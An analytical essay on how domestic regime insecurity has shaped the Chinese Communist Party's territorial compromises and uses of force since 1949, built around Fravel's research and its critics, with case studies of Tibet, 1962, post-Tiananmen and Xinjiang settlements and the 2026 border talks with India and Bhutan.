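# Regime insecurity and the Chinese Communist Party's decisions to use force

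## What is regime insecurity, and how could it affect a decision to use force?

Regime insecurity is the belief of a country's leaders that people or events inside the country threaten their hold on power. A rebellion in a border province, a famine or a wave of protest can produce it. It seems to affect how governments behave abroad, though political scientists disagree about how. According to an old theory, leaders in trouble start wars to distract their people. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that such leaders are often more willing to settle disputes with their neighbours, because they already have an enemy at home.

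The Chinese Communist Party's history since it took power in 1949 is relevant to both ideas. The party has faced a revolt in Tibet, a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people, and the protests of 1989. It has also had territorial disputes with every country on its land border, as well as over Taiwan and several groups of small islands. Fravel counts twenty-three disputes up to 2005 and finds that China offered concessions in seventeen of them. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) finds that China used force in six. Some disputes, including the one with India, are in both groups.

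### What exactly is in danger

Three things can be at risk, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the state, meaning its territory, people and independence, whoever governs, which is the concern of national security in the ordinary sense. The second is the party's rule. The party uses the term "political security" for the safety of its rule and of the socialist system. The third is the position of an individual leader, who can lose his post while the party stays in power.

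During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's personal authority rose while the party's organization broke down. Between 1966 and 1969 he turned crowds of young radicals against the party's own officials, and for a time much of the central government, including the foreign ministry, stopped working. Fravel does not treat the early part of this period as regime insecurity, because the senior leaders created the chaos themselves and society did not at first threaten them.

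At other times the state and the party are in danger together. The Tibetan revolt of 1959 threatened both China's territory and the party's authority. According to Fravel, China's leaders regard unification with Taiwan as inseparable from the party's legitimacy, so an American move there affects both the state and the party, and it is hard to tell which one Beijing is defending. The same difficulty arises with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Beijing could see a US lead in AGI as a danger to China, to the party, or to both.

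Fravel divides internal threats into two kinds. Rebellions challenge the government's control of land and matter most near a border, where a neighbouring country can shelter the rebels. Mass unrest challenges the government's legitimacy and matters wherever it happens, because it takes up the leaders' attention and money. Neither kind includes quarrels among the leaders.

### When China has used force

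Fravel's list of sixteen uses of force covers territorial disputes only. It takes in occupations, blockades, raids, clashes and wars, and it ignores small skirmishes unless China seized land in them. With Korea and two other episodes added, the main dates are these:

- 1950–53: war in Korea against US-led forces
- 1950–55: fighting over coastal islands held by the Nationalists, the losers of China's civil war, who had withdrawn to Taiwan; it included the shelling of Jinmen in 1954 and the seizure of the Dachens in 1955
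- 1958: shelling of Jinmen and Mazu
- 1959–61: expansion in Aksai Chin, which India claims
- 1962: offensive along the Indian border
- 1965: clashes on the Indian border during India's war with Pakistan
- 1967: clashes with Indian troops at Nathu La
- 1969: ambush of Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island
- 1974: seizure of the Crescent Group in the Paracel Islands
- 1979: invasion of Vietnam
- 1980, 1981 and 1984: assaults on hilltops along the Vietnamese border
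- 1986: occupation of Sumdurong Chu, on the Indian border
- 1988: occupation of six features in the Spratly Islands
- 1994: occupation of Mischief Reef, also in the Spratlys
- 1995–96: missile tests off Taiwan

Fravel leaves out the 1965 and 1979 conflicts because China was not seeking land in either. That makes sense in a study of territorial disputes, but it is a drawback for anyone interested in domestic motives, since a war that a leader started for reasons at home might well have no territorial aim and so would be excluded. His count also ends in 2005, before incidents such as the deadly fight between Chinese and Indian soldiers in the Galwan valley in 2020.

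### Five routes from trouble at home to behaviour abroad

**Diversion** means that leaders who are losing support start a conflict with a foreign country, expecting the public to rally behind them. If diversion explains a use of force, unrest should come first, and the foreign side should have done nothing new that would explain the timing. The leaders should also publicize the crisis, because the public can't rally around a skirmish it hasn't heard about. The best evidence would be a leadership document, written before the fighting, that weighs its effect on public opinion. The whole leadership would benefit from reduced unrest. Fravel finds no independent role for diversion in China's territorial disputes.

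**Compromise.** A leader with a claim to a neighbour's land can do nothing, use force or offer a deal. Doing nothing is usually safest, because he risks neither defeat nor the accusation that he gave away the country's land. Trouble at home makes it riskier, because a neighbour on bad terms with him may let rebels keep bases on its side of the border, or may step in itself. So he offers land in return for help, such as a closed border, the return of fugitives, more trade, or a statement that the rebellious province belongs to China. Sometimes he only wants quiet on the border, so that he can use troops and money elsewhere. Fravel calls the result a "diversionary peace".

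The idea behind this is omnibalancing, a term from the political scientist Steven David. David argued that leaders consider all the threats to their survival, foreign and domestic, and align with a lesser one against the most pressing. He developed the idea to explain alliances in what people then called the Third World, from which he excluded China. Fravel applied it to China and extended it from alliances to cooperation in general.

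The idea that regime insecurity leads China to compromise over territory can be tested mostly by dates. Offers should follow unrest and become rare in calm years, and the case is stronger if the same government had refused to talk shortly before the unrest began. China should also get something in return for the land. A rival explanation is that China settled with small neighbours to win them over against a big one, but this is much weaker if the offers came before the quarrel with the big power turned serious. The argument is also limited by the value of the land. Fravel expects domestic unrest to make China more willing to compromise over remote mountain borders, but not over Taiwan.

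**A magnified threat.** Fravel measures a state's position in a dispute, or its claim strength, by how much of the contested land it holds and how much force it can use there. He argues that states tend to fight when that position is weakening, for example because the rival builds posts, moves up troops or signs an alliance. As in preventive war, the state fights now because it fears having to fight or bargain later from a weaker position.

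Trouble at home makes leaders overestimate how much ground they are losing to a rival. They assume that the rival acted because it saw their weakness and that it will keep pushing. They doubt that they could resist more pressure later, and they may also fear that a weak response would set off unrest.

Domestic trouble therefore amplifies the effect of a foreign provocation but does not lead to force without one. Diversion differs mainly in requiring no provocation. Both explanations predict fighting in years of domestic trouble, so a correlation between unrest and war cannot distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them using the order of events, together with documents in which leaders connect the foreign move to the domestic trouble. In a June 1962 speech, for example, Premier Zhou Enlai complained that the Americans, the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek and the Soviet leadership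 were all exploiting China's difficulties.

China went to war with India in 1962, when conditions at home were bad. In 1986–87 the two armies faced each other again on the same border but did not go to war. Fravel offers China's greater stability at home as one reason, but he also cites the much smaller area of the Indian advance and China's ability to match India's deployments. The comparison is consistent with insecurity acting as an amplifier, but it does not isolate that effect.

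**Mobilisation.** A government may want tension abroad because it is about to ask its people for a great effort. Fravel accepts that this helps to explain the crisis of August 1958, when Mao was launching the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to force rapid economic growth through mass labour. But he thinks it explains only the timing, because the army had begun preparing months earlier for other reasons. Evidence for this motive would be a crisis timed to the campaign and speeches telling officials that the tension is useful. One would also expect the leaders to keep the fighting limited, since a full-scale war would use up labour and steel that the campaign needs. This motive does not require regime insecurity, because leaders can pursue such a campaign out of ambition rather than fear, and ambition seems the better description of early 1958.

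A leader may also use force to strengthen his position against rivals in the party. This motive is the hardest to prove, and neither of Fravel's articles discusses it. A war gives a leader a reason to take personal charge and promote his friends, and a way to make critics look disloyal. If that was the purpose, the war should come near a party congress or a dispute over a leadership post, whether or not there were riots or famine. There might be a record of him overruling colleagues who objected. Afterwards, his allies should hold the military commands and his opponents should have lost their posts.

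A leader's political gains from a war are weak evidence that he started it to get them, because a war that goes reasonably well strengthens a leader whatever his motive. Showing that motive requires evidence that he expected the gain beforehand and that it affected his choice. People rarely write such reasoning down.

### Who decides

On paper, the party's top bodies are the Politburo, which has around two dozen members, and its seven-member Standing Committee, which Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained* describes as the country's highest decision-making body. The Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's army.

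In practice, China's leaders have decided to use force in different ways. In early July 1954 the Politburo itself resolved to use force in the Taiwan Strait and told the PLA to draw up a plan. In 1958 Mao ran the planning through the Commission. The air force sent it a plan in January, on Mao's instructions, and two generals in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, submitted theirs in April. In 1962 Lei Yingfu, a senior planner on the General Staff, reported to the Commission that only fighting would stop the Indian advance. The leaders settled on an offensive in early October, and the General Staff issued an advance order on 8 October. Mao did not set out the reasons for war to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo until 18 October, two days before the attack. He seems to have been explaining a decision already made, although the surviving accounts are thin and the real deliberation may have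 taken place at earlier meetings.

The same few leaders also decided on concessions. Over ten days in Hangzhou in January 1960, the Standing Committee agreed to settle the borders with India, Burma and Nepal through compromise.

The Central Military Commission had seven members when it formed in October 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *中共軍委副主席張升民要求全軍*, a Taiwanese news report of November 2026. Two vice-chairmen and three other members have since fallen from power, leaving only President Xi Jinping, who chairs it, and General Zhang Shengmin. The PLA works under a "chairman responsibility system", which gives Xi final authority. Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo in October 2026; before that, according to Mint's *Who Is Zhang Shengmin?*, the purges had left it without any soldiers. Zhang Youxia, once the highest-ranking officer after Xi, lost his party membership after accusations of disloyalty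 and of forming factions. Whatever lay behind those charges, fewer people are now in a position to argue with Xi about a war or to see how he decides on one.

### What the evidence is made of

Witnesses matter because the party's archives are largely closed. Fravel, who describes his access to archival material as limited, works from what Chinese presses have published since the 1980s: official party and army histories, memoirs, and day-by-day chronicles of leaders' lives, along with oral histories, police training manuals and provincial gazetteers. These sources are far richer than anything scholars had during the Cold War, but they are selective, and a surprising amount rests on a few people. Mao's case for war at the October 1962 meeting comes from the memoirs of Lei Yingfu, the officer who had recommended force in August. Lei is also the source for Mao's complaint that restraint after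 1954 had made China look weak. The account of the Hangzhou meeting comes from the recollections of another participant, Wu Lengxi, who ran the state news agency.

Most of the publishers are part of the party or the army, which biases the record. Army historians who call the 1962 war a counterattack in self-defence have good reason to print Mao's worries about Indian encroachment, but not a remark that the war would help him against his colleagues. One would therefore expect the published papers to show leaders reacting to a foreign threat, whether or not they had other motives. The absence of papers on diversion or personal rivalry is weaker evidence against those motives than it would be in an open archive.

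Some sources did not pass through the party's editors. In 1966 the Hoover Institution in California published issues of an internal PLA bulletin. In one issue, the army linked peaceful borders to the settling of China's frontier regions. Soviet records include a few conversations, such as one in May 1959 in which Deng Xiaoping told the Soviet ambassador that China would have to wait for unification with Taiwan. For some episodes there is almost no evidence. Fravel calls his conclusions about the 1967 clash tentative, and the reasons for the occupation of Mischief Reef indeterminate.

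## When has the party given up territorial claims because it felt threatened at home?

Fravel argues that the party gave up territorial claims in four periods: after the 1959 revolt in Tibet, after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, after the protests of 1989, and during separatist violence in the 1990s in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uighurs. The settlements after the famine are the hardest to interpret because they came in the same year as the war with India. The other three cases are easier to interpret, though the evidence for them is uneven.

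### What a government can buy with land

An open border dispute hurts a government even in quiet years, because the neighbour distrusts a country that claims part of its land and cooperates less on trade and policing. The dispute does more harm during unrest, when the government needs the neighbour's help. Fravel points out that the neighbour can close the border, hand over fugitives, attack rebel camps itself, or let the government's troops pursue rebels across the border without a clash.

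Neighbouring states cannot help the party suppress protests in Beijing, but after unrest in the cities, foreign recognition makes it harder for opponents to present the government as illegitimate. Whatever form the help takes, the leaders weigh it against the value of the land, so they give up land they value more only when the threat at home is greater.

The party's hold on China's border regions was weak from the start. Han Chinese make up more than 90 per cent of the population but live mostly on about 40 per cent of the land. Tibetans, Mongols, Uighurs and other minorities live on the rest, which includes most of the land border. The emperors had governed these regions through local rulers, so the party inherited few officials or institutions there. Of the 135 counties on the land border, 107 are ethnic autonomous areas, and before 1949 many of their people had closer economic and cultural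 ties with the neighbouring country than with the rest of China.

### Where China has offered land, and where it has not

Fravel sorts the twenty-three disputes into three types. "Homeland" disputes concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, which the party regards as core Chinese territory that earlier governments lost. China has never offered a compromise in any of them, and it recovered Hong Kong and Macao without one. Within eighteen months of talks, Britain went from demanding sovereignty over Hong Kong after 1997 to bargaining over the details of the handover, and Portugal then gave way over Macao. China promised to keep existing institutions in both places, but it already wanted to do so to protect investment.

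"Offshore" disputes concern four groups of small islands. China gave up one of them, White Dragon Tail Island in the Tonkin Gulf, and has never offered to compromise over the Paracels, the Spratlys or the Senkakus, which Japan controls. China loses little by continuing to claim these islands, because they have no restive population and a rival claimant could offer little in return except diplomatic support.

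The remaining sixteen are "frontier" disputes along the land border, and China has offered a compromise at least once in each. That brings the number of disputes with an offer to seventeen, and China and its neighbours have settled fifteen of them. China has also settled the disputes over Hong Kong and Macao, where it offered no compromise, so it has settled seventeen in total.

Since China compromised in all sixteen frontier disputes, insecurity cannot explain which of them it chose. It can only explain when, so Fravel's case depends heavily on dates. He finds two offers before 1960 and no new ones between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. The rest cluster around 1960, 1962–64 and the years after 1989, with a last one in 2004. His figures for the frontier disputes are:

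| Neighbour | First boundary agreement | Disputed area (km²) | What China kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 1960 | 1,909 | 18% |
| Nepal | 1960 | 2,476, without Mount Everest | 6%, and half of Everest |
| North Korea | 1962 | 1,165 | 40% of a crater lake |
| Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29% |
| Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806, without K2 | 60%, but it transferred 1,942 km² to Pakistan |
| Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,381 | None |
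| Soviet Union, eastern sector | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52% of the river islands |
| Laos | 1991 | 18 | 50%, reportedly |
| Russia, western sector | 1994 | No data | The line each side already held |
| Kazakhstan | 1994 | 2,420 | About 22% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996 | 3,656 | About 32% |
| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50% |
| Tajikistan | 1999 | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamir mountains; half of other sectors |
| Russia, two strategic river islands | 2004 | 408 | 50% |
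| India | None | 125,000 | Offered to keep 26% |
| Bhutan | None | 1,128 | Reportedly offered to keep 24% |

These percentages measure what China gave up as a share of what it had claimed, and it did not always hold that land. In the Pamirs it kept about 1,000 of 28,000 square kilometres, but it was giving up a nineteenth-century claim to mountains that Soviet and then Tajik officials governed. Some figures are also uncertain. China and North Korea have never published their treaty, and the historian Shen Zhihua, working from Foreign Ministry files, puts China's share of the lake at 45.5 per cent. Xia Yafeng (2017), in *中國領土爭端的回顧與展望*, reports that figure in a review of a rival book by the political scientist Eric Hyer, who thinks China kept only about 30 per cent of the disputed land in its settlements overall. So both sides of the argument agree that China was generous but disagree about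 why.

### Tibet, 1959–60

China occupied Tibet in 1951 and at first governed it through the Dalai Lama and the existing Tibetan institutions. In the mid-1950s, armed uprisings began to spread from Kham, a Tibetan area of Sichuan province. By the winter of 1958–59, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main roads. Chinese troops did not garrison all of Tibet's southern border until after the revolt.

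Until then China had avoided settling the borders in this region. In 1954 Zhou Enlai and Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, touched on the subject and agreed to set it aside. In 1956 Nepal asked for talks and China put them off. Talks with Burma stalled early in 1957, when China would not accept Burmese demands over four areas.

On 25 August 1959 Chinese troops chasing rebels south clashed with Indian soldiers near Longju. Chinese leaders believed that India was sheltering rebels and letting them use bases on its soil. Zhou ordered an investigation, and on 8 September Mao convened the Politburo, which agreed to prepare to negotiate a settlement of the whole border with India. On 24 September Zhou wrote to the Burmese prime minister, Ne Win, proposing new talks. On 9 October he told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was ready to discuss its border with Nepal too. After a second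 clash with Indian troops in late October, Zhou offered to meet Nehru, but Nehru was still refusing in December.

The Hangzhou meeting of January 1960 endorsed compromise and extended it to China's other borders. Burma signed a preliminary agreement on 28 January, in which China accepted many of the demands it had rejected three years earlier. Nepal's prime minister, Bishweshwar Koirala, reached a preliminary agreement in Beijing in March. Nepal agreed to regulate movement across the border and increase trade, and it let Chinese troops carry out limited operations on its territory against Tibetan rebels. Burma allowed similar operations against Nationalist soldiers who had taken refuge there after the civil war. Fravel's argument predicts an exchange very close to this one.

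China had more to gain from a settlement with India than from those with Burma and Nepal. Zhou drafted the plan for his talks with Nehru himself, and at best he hoped for a similar agreement. Both earlier agreements suggested that China would accept the McMahon Line, the boundary that Britain drew between India and Tibet in 1913–14 and that no Chinese government had ratified. In April 1960, at their sixth meeting in New Delhi, Zhou offered to recognise India's position in the east if India accepted Chinese sovereignty over Aksai Chin in the west. Each side would have kept most of what it already held, so China's concession was to drop its claim to the eastern sector. Rider and Owsiak's *On Dangerous Ground* also describes China as willing to make significant concessions to India at the time, though it relies partly on Fravel for this.

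The talks failed, and according to Xia, Hyer attributes this to Chinese leaders having misread Nehru. They expected India, as a fellow victim of imperialism, to see the old boundary as illegitimate, but Nehru regarded it as a product of India's own history. Once the quarrel was public, he could not give way.

Tibet also provides some of the best written evidence of motive. In May 1960 the army's General Staff issued regulations that set out the leadership's policy that stability in the south-west required stability outside the border as well as inside it. Fravel thinks China would probably not have opened these negotiations without the revolt.

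That is probably too strong. Shen Zhihua (2014), in *冷戰年代中國處理陸地邊界糾紛的方針*, dates the policy of settling borders through negotiation to the mid-1950s, when Zhou oversaw its drafting. The policy then aimed to calm China's surroundings and break out of what the party saw as an imperialist blockade. Zhou and the Burmese leader U Nu had agreed as early as 1954 to settle their border when the time was right. So by 1959 the party already had a policy of compromise.

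China had not acted on this policy before the 1959 revolt in Tibet. It was still turning Nepal away in 1956, and in 1957 it refused Burma terms that it largely accepted in 1960. The revolt explains this change better than a general policy from years before. It also explains why China approached all three neighbours that disputed Tibet's border within a few weeks. On this evidence, the revolt seems to have determined when China acted on its existing policy, and on what terms.

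### After Tiananmen

In 1989 the party used the army against protesters in Beijing, Western governments imposed sanctions, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Deng Xiaoping wanted to keep the economic reforms going, which required foreign money and markets, so he set out to improve relations with China's neighbors. In 1990 Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, called diplomacy "the extension of internal affairs".

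The largest settlement of these years was with the Soviet Union, which took the initiative. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted that where the eastern border ran along rivers, it should follow the main channel, as China had long demanded. Formal talks began in 1987. Before the 1989 Tiananmen protests, China insisted on settling the eastern and western sectors together. Afterwards it agreed to take them separately, meetings became more frequent in 1990, and the two governments signed the eastern agreement in 1991. Its terms were almost identical to those of a 1964 draft. The protests therefore explain why China conceded on procedure and why the talks sped up, but not the decision to negotiate or the division of the islands.

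China and Laos opened talks in early 1990 and divided their small disputed area evenly the next year. Talks with Vietnam began in 1991 and led to an agreement on principles in 1993, but the two sides did not conclude a treaty until 1999. They had fought a war in 1979 and clashed along the border for another decade, so they had to clear minefields, and officials on both sides opposed concessions to a former enemy. The Chinese army reportedly withdrew its members from the joint working group in protest. Land deals can thus create risks at home for leaders even when they hope the deals will make them safer.

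China also signed agreements with India in 1993 and 1996 to reduce the risk of clashes, and in 1996 it reportedly offered again to give up its claim in the east if India gave up its claim in the west.

China split the disputed land almost evenly with Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, which was far less generous than its settlement with Nepal, where it kept only 6 per cent. This fits Fravel's reasoning reasonably well, because in 1990 China had no rebels for these neighbours to expel. But two governments might also agree to an even split for ordinary reasons, and there is less evidence here than in the Tibetan case that trouble at home determined the terms.

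### Xinjiang and its new neighbours

In the early 1990s there were demonstrations, bombings, assassinations and armed clashes with the security forces in Xinjiang. The violence was small compared with the Tibetan revolt, but it came soon after Tiananmen and in a region bordering the former Soviet Union, which had broken up in 1991. China now had disputes with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan over more than 34,000 square kilometres. All three were weak, and Tajikistan was in a civil war, so it was a good time for China to press its claims.

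China opened talks with Kazakhstan within a year of the Soviet collapse, and by 2002 it had given up most of the disputed land in its disputes with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. In return, Kazakhstan repatriated suspected separatists, closed newspapers and dissolved political parties. Kyrgyzstan's president, Askar Akayev, promised at the signing of a border agreement that nobody would use his country's soil against China. In a leaked 1996 document, the Central Committee told officials to secure Xinjiang's border and to use diplomacy to make the neighbours restrict separatist activity. The document shows what China wanted from these governments, but Fravel does not quote any passage about giving up land in exchange.

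These disputes had been part of the Soviet border talks, so the break-up of the Soviet Union gave China a reason to reopen them just as the violence in Xinjiang grew. The timing alone therefore cannot show how much each cause mattered. Fravel also learned from interviews in Beijing that, before the Soviet collapse, China had considered dropping its claim to the Pamirs, the largest of these concessions by area, in exchange for Heixiazi, or Black Bear Island, a strategic island at the junction of the Amur and Ussuri rivers. The unrest in Xinjiang probably changed what China asked for in return.

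### Moscow and Washington as the explanation

*The Pragmatic Dragon* (Hyer, 2015) explains the same settlements through China's relations with the great powers. In the early 1960s China was on bad terms with the United States, the Soviet Union and India at once, and it compromised with smaller neighbours to escape isolation. Hyer argues that it did so again after 1989, and that in Central Asia it also wanted to limit American, Russian and Turkish influence and prevent Islamist unrest in Xinjiang. Kai Chen's review of the book highlights Hyer's claim that China valued a stable border more than the return of land it considered its own. Zhang Qingmin (2013) similarly stresses that China treated borders as part of its wider diplomatic strategy, in *中国解决陆地边界经验对解决海洋边界的启示*, a study of what the land settlements could teach China about its sea disputes.

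Fravel replies that China approached Burma, Nepal and India between September 1959 and April 1960, when its relations with Moscow were still cordial despite disagreements since 1958. The Soviet Union did not withdraw its technical experts until July 1960 or agree to give India military aid until 1961. Rivalry with India does not explain the offers either, because a government competing with India for influence over Nepal and Burma would hardly have offered India land as well. This seems convincing for 1959–60.

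The evidence is less conclusive for later periods. China drafted its eastern border agreement with Moscow in 1990 and signed it in May 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. Chinese military spending did not rise to match the change in the balance of power. In Central Asia, China signed many of its agreements before American interest in Caspian oil grew in the mid-1990s, and all but one before American troops arrived in force in late 2001. These dates are evidence against the idea that China settled its borders to contain the United States. They are much weaker evidence against Hyer's broader claim that China wanted to end its isolation, because the isolation after 1989 resulted from the party's crackdown, and friendly neighbours helped with both isolation and insecurity at home.

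Hyer's account has problems too. Xia criticizes it for describing China's strategic interests in general terms, seldom showing leaders making decisions, and not using the tens of thousands of Foreign Ministry files that China opened between 2004 and 2008. Territorial concessions also did not reliably win allies, since Mongolia's leader declared his support for Moscow on the evening of the day he signed the border treaty with China.

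The 1964 border talks with the Soviet Union are a particular problem for both rival theories. Negotiators had agreed on the eastern sector, and signing would have greatly improved China's position. In July, however, Mao told Japanese visitors that China had not yet settled accounts over land lost to the tsars, and the talks never resumed after the summer recess. Fravel attributes this to both the remark and the fall of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October. Xia, drawing on the historian Li Danhui, thinks Mao meant to provoke Khrushchev because he needed the Soviet Union as an ideological enemy for the political campaign he was planning at home. If so, domestic politics prevented a settlement that both theories would predict.

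Shen offers a third explanation in his other 2014 article, *事與願違*, which attributes the results to leaders who did not yet think in terms of a modern nation-state. He finds that two ideas dominated their thinking, the old view of China as a "Celestial Empire" and the newer ideal of world revolution. In *Undesired outcomes*, Shen and Lovell (2015) similarly argue that the leaders lacked a clear idea of national sovereignty and used territory to bargain for wider foreign-policy goals. This may well explain why China gave away so much in the 1960s. It explains the timing of the offers less well, since such attitudes do not change whenever a revolt begins or ends. It also fits the later settlements poorly, because by 2002 China's leaders had a firm idea of sovereignty and still settled for 4 per cent of the Pamirs.

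### Compromises without unrest, and unrest without compromise

Fravel lists three offers that his theory does not explain. In 1956 China opened talks with Burma after border patrols clashed, and offered to exchange some areas, mainly to avoid further fighting near the Nationalist bases. In 1957 Mao ordered the transfer of White Dragon Tail Island to North Vietnam to help it against the United States. In October 2004, in the most recent settlement on Fravel's list, China agreed to divide Heixiazi and another river island with Russia. Fravel sees no internal threat at that time and attributes the agreement to a wish for closer ties with Moscow. These cases show that China will also give up land for purely diplomatic reasons.

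During the Cultural Revolution, China was in severe disorder but offered no territorial concessions. Fravel sets this period aside because the leaders made the chaos themselves, but he counts the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward as a threat, and leaders caused that too. He therefore has to distinguish disorder that leaders want from disorder that they fear, which is reasonable but requires judging what they were thinking. The paralysis of the foreign ministry is a simpler explanation for the worst months, since few diplomats were at work to make an offer.

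Taffer, in *State strategy in territorial conflict*, questions Fravel's categories. Fravel has states choose between compromise, force and delay, but Taffer points out that a state may use force to delay a settlement and keep its claim alive. He also thinks Fravel defines cooperation too narrowly. The 1993 and 1996 agreements with India, for instance, made the border safer but fall outside the definition because they gave up no land. This matters less for the settlements in the table, where a claim was clearly enough transferred or abandoned, than for periods that Fravel classes as delay.

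Tibetans rioted in Lhasa in March 2008, and deadly riots broke out in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, in July 2009, but neither led to a settlement with India or Bhutan. Fravel had partly anticipated this in 2005, when he observed that the Chinese state had become much stronger in its frontier regions. A government with enough police, roads and garrisons has less need to give up territory in return for a neighbour's help. If that is right, Fravel's argument describes how a weak state behaves and is a poor guide to what the party would do now.

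### India and Bhutan in 2026

India and Bhutan are China's only land neighbours without a boundary agreement. In 2005 Fravel expected external factors to matter more than regime insecurity in any final settlement with India, and recent events are at least consistent with that. In October 2024 China and India ended a standoff of more than four years in Ladakh, at the western end of the border. On 25 August 2026 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, held the 25th round of border talks between the two countries' special representatives.

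The Chinese and Indian special representatives again promised to seek a "package solution" and will next meet in India in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). Wang Yi said the relationship now had global and strategic significance. The Indian side had a similar emphasis, speaking of a political settlement in the context of both countries' long-term interests, according to The Indian Express' *Ajit Doval, Wang Yi look to ‘make progress on boundary delimitation’* (2026).

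Neither government gave details of any progress on drawing the border, according to Hindustan Times' *India stresses border peace key to ties as Doval meets Wang Yi*. The article also mentions reports that troops had confronted each other a few weeks earlier in Arunachal Pradesh, at the eastern end of the border. Below the special representatives, one group of experts is looking for parts of the border that the two sides could agree on early, and another deals with border management.

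China and Bhutan are holding boundary talks more often. The two governments signed a memorandum on a "three-step roadmap" in October 2021, and in 2023 they held their first full round of boundary talks in seven years. Their experts met once in 2024, once in 2025 and twice in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. At the spring 2026 meeting in Beijing, a technical team discussed the boundary's course in undisputed areas, according to the *Joint Press Release of the 15th Expert Group Meeting* (2026) from Bhutan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In October the experts met again in Thimphu, Bhutan's capital, and the technical team reached a "positive understanding" about its next steps.

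The remaining differences include Doklam, a plateau near the narrow corridor that connects India's north-eastern states to the rest of the country. Chinese road-building there led to a standoff with Indian troops in 2017. India Today's *China, Bhutan agree to build on ‘positive momentum’ in border talks* reports that in 2020 China also laid claim to Bhutan's Sakteng Wildlife Sanctuary. China does not seem to have needed help at its border when it made this new claim against a small neighbour with which it has no formal diplomatic relations.

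## Why did China compromise with most of its neighbours in 1962 but attack India?

In 1962 China's leaders faced the aftermath of a famine, an exodus from Xinjiang and a possible invasion from Taiwan. They opened border talks that year with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan and offered land to all three. In October they sent the army against India. The same leaders made both choices within months, so trouble at home cannot by itself explain why China bargained with some neighbours and fought another. India's actions must be part of the explanation.

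### Famine, flight and an invasion scare

Grain output in 1960 was about three-quarters of its 1958 level, and the economy shrank by 27 per cent in 1961. Mao stepped back from day-to-day domestic decisions, while Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping oversaw the recovery. The Central Committee decided to move 25 million people out of the cities. This reduced the pressure on the cities and, Fravel presumes, made unrest less likely.

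In April and May 1962 more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union, and violent protests broke out in Yining, a town near the border. (Fravel's 2005 article gives the year as 1960, but his later article dates the unrest to 1962.) The army had eight frontier stations and 110 soldiers on that border, so it could do little to stop the exodus. Chinese leaders believed that Moscow was issuing false identity papers to Kazakhs and Uighurs and urging them over the radio to leave.

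Meanwhile Chiang Kai-shek was mobilising his forces on Taiwan because he saw the famine as a chance to return to the mainland. He threatened the party itself, since he meant to replace its government and not just take territory. By late May China's leaders had concluded that he was serious. In early June the Central Military Commission told five coastal provinces to prepare for an attack and sent five divisions to the region.

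Zhou Enlai also called his ambassador to Poland, Wang Bingnan, back from holiday to find out what the Americans intended. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors met regularly in Warsaw. On 23 June the American ambassador, John Cabot, told Wang that his government did not intend to support an attack on the mainland. Washington also dissuaded Chiang from going ahead. Because of the assurance, China could move troops to the Indian border with less fear of a war on its coast.

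### Talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan

China refused to hold border talks with North Korea in the early 1950s and in 1960, put off Mongolia in 1957 and 1960, and declined Pakistani proposals in 1959 and 1961. In 1962 it changed its mind about all three within a few months. On 28 February it agreed to consider talks with Pakistan, and the two governments announced the talks in May. On 13 April it proposed negotiations to Mongolia, and when Mongolia did not answer, Zhou pressed the Mongolian ambassador in early May. Zhou discussed the border with the North Korean ambassador in June.

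By the end of 1962 China had reached a draft or final agreement with each of them. It gave up most of the disputed land to Mongolia and North Korea. Talks with Afghanistan and the Soviet Union followed.

Fravel argues that China's leaders wanted quiet borders while they rebuilt the economy. His best written evidence is a January 1962 letter in which three foreign-policy advisers told Zhou and other senior leaders that economic recovery was linked to easing tensions abroad. The letter supports the general policy, though Fravel does not report that it recommended giving up land.

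The timing of China's compromises fits the economic crisis better than the trouble in Xinjiang. China agreed to consider talks with Pakistan at the end of February, before the Kazakhs fled. It approached Mongolia during the exodus, when the northern and western borders must have looked much less safe.

China also had diplomatic reasons to settle. Fravel thinks it made agreements with two fellow communist governments partly to encourage Moscow to do the same, and in December the *People's Daily* held up the Mongolian agreement as an example to other socialist countries. He rejects the idea that China was gathering allies against Moscow, because Pakistan belonged to an anti-communist alliance, North Korea was already on China's side, and China had not tried to settle with any of these neighbours in 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts. That argument does not address how useful Pakistan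 was to China against India, Pakistan's main enemy. Fravel links the timing of the agreements to China's failure to get India to negotiate, so the quarrel with India probably helped the other neighbours get settlements.

### What makes a state fight over land

China's attack on India is the central case for Fravel's argument that states fight when their claim strength is falling. Claim strength means the land a state holds and the force it can use there. A government with a strong and stable claim can wait, since time and diplomacy will probably favour it. If the other side improves its position, the government has more to lose by waiting. It may then use force, either to seize land before its rival does or to show that it will defend its claim.

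A rival can weaken a state's claim to land without moving troops forward, by building roads, holding elections or declaring the land part of one of its own provinces. Each side may think it is only defending what it has, but its steps look like advances to the other.

Governments also react more strongly when the land is valuable. Fravel expects force to be most likely when a rival presses an important claim while the state has other troubles at home or abroad. In his theory, trouble at home therefore makes a government more willing to compromise with neighbours who do not challenge its position, but more alarmed by one who does.

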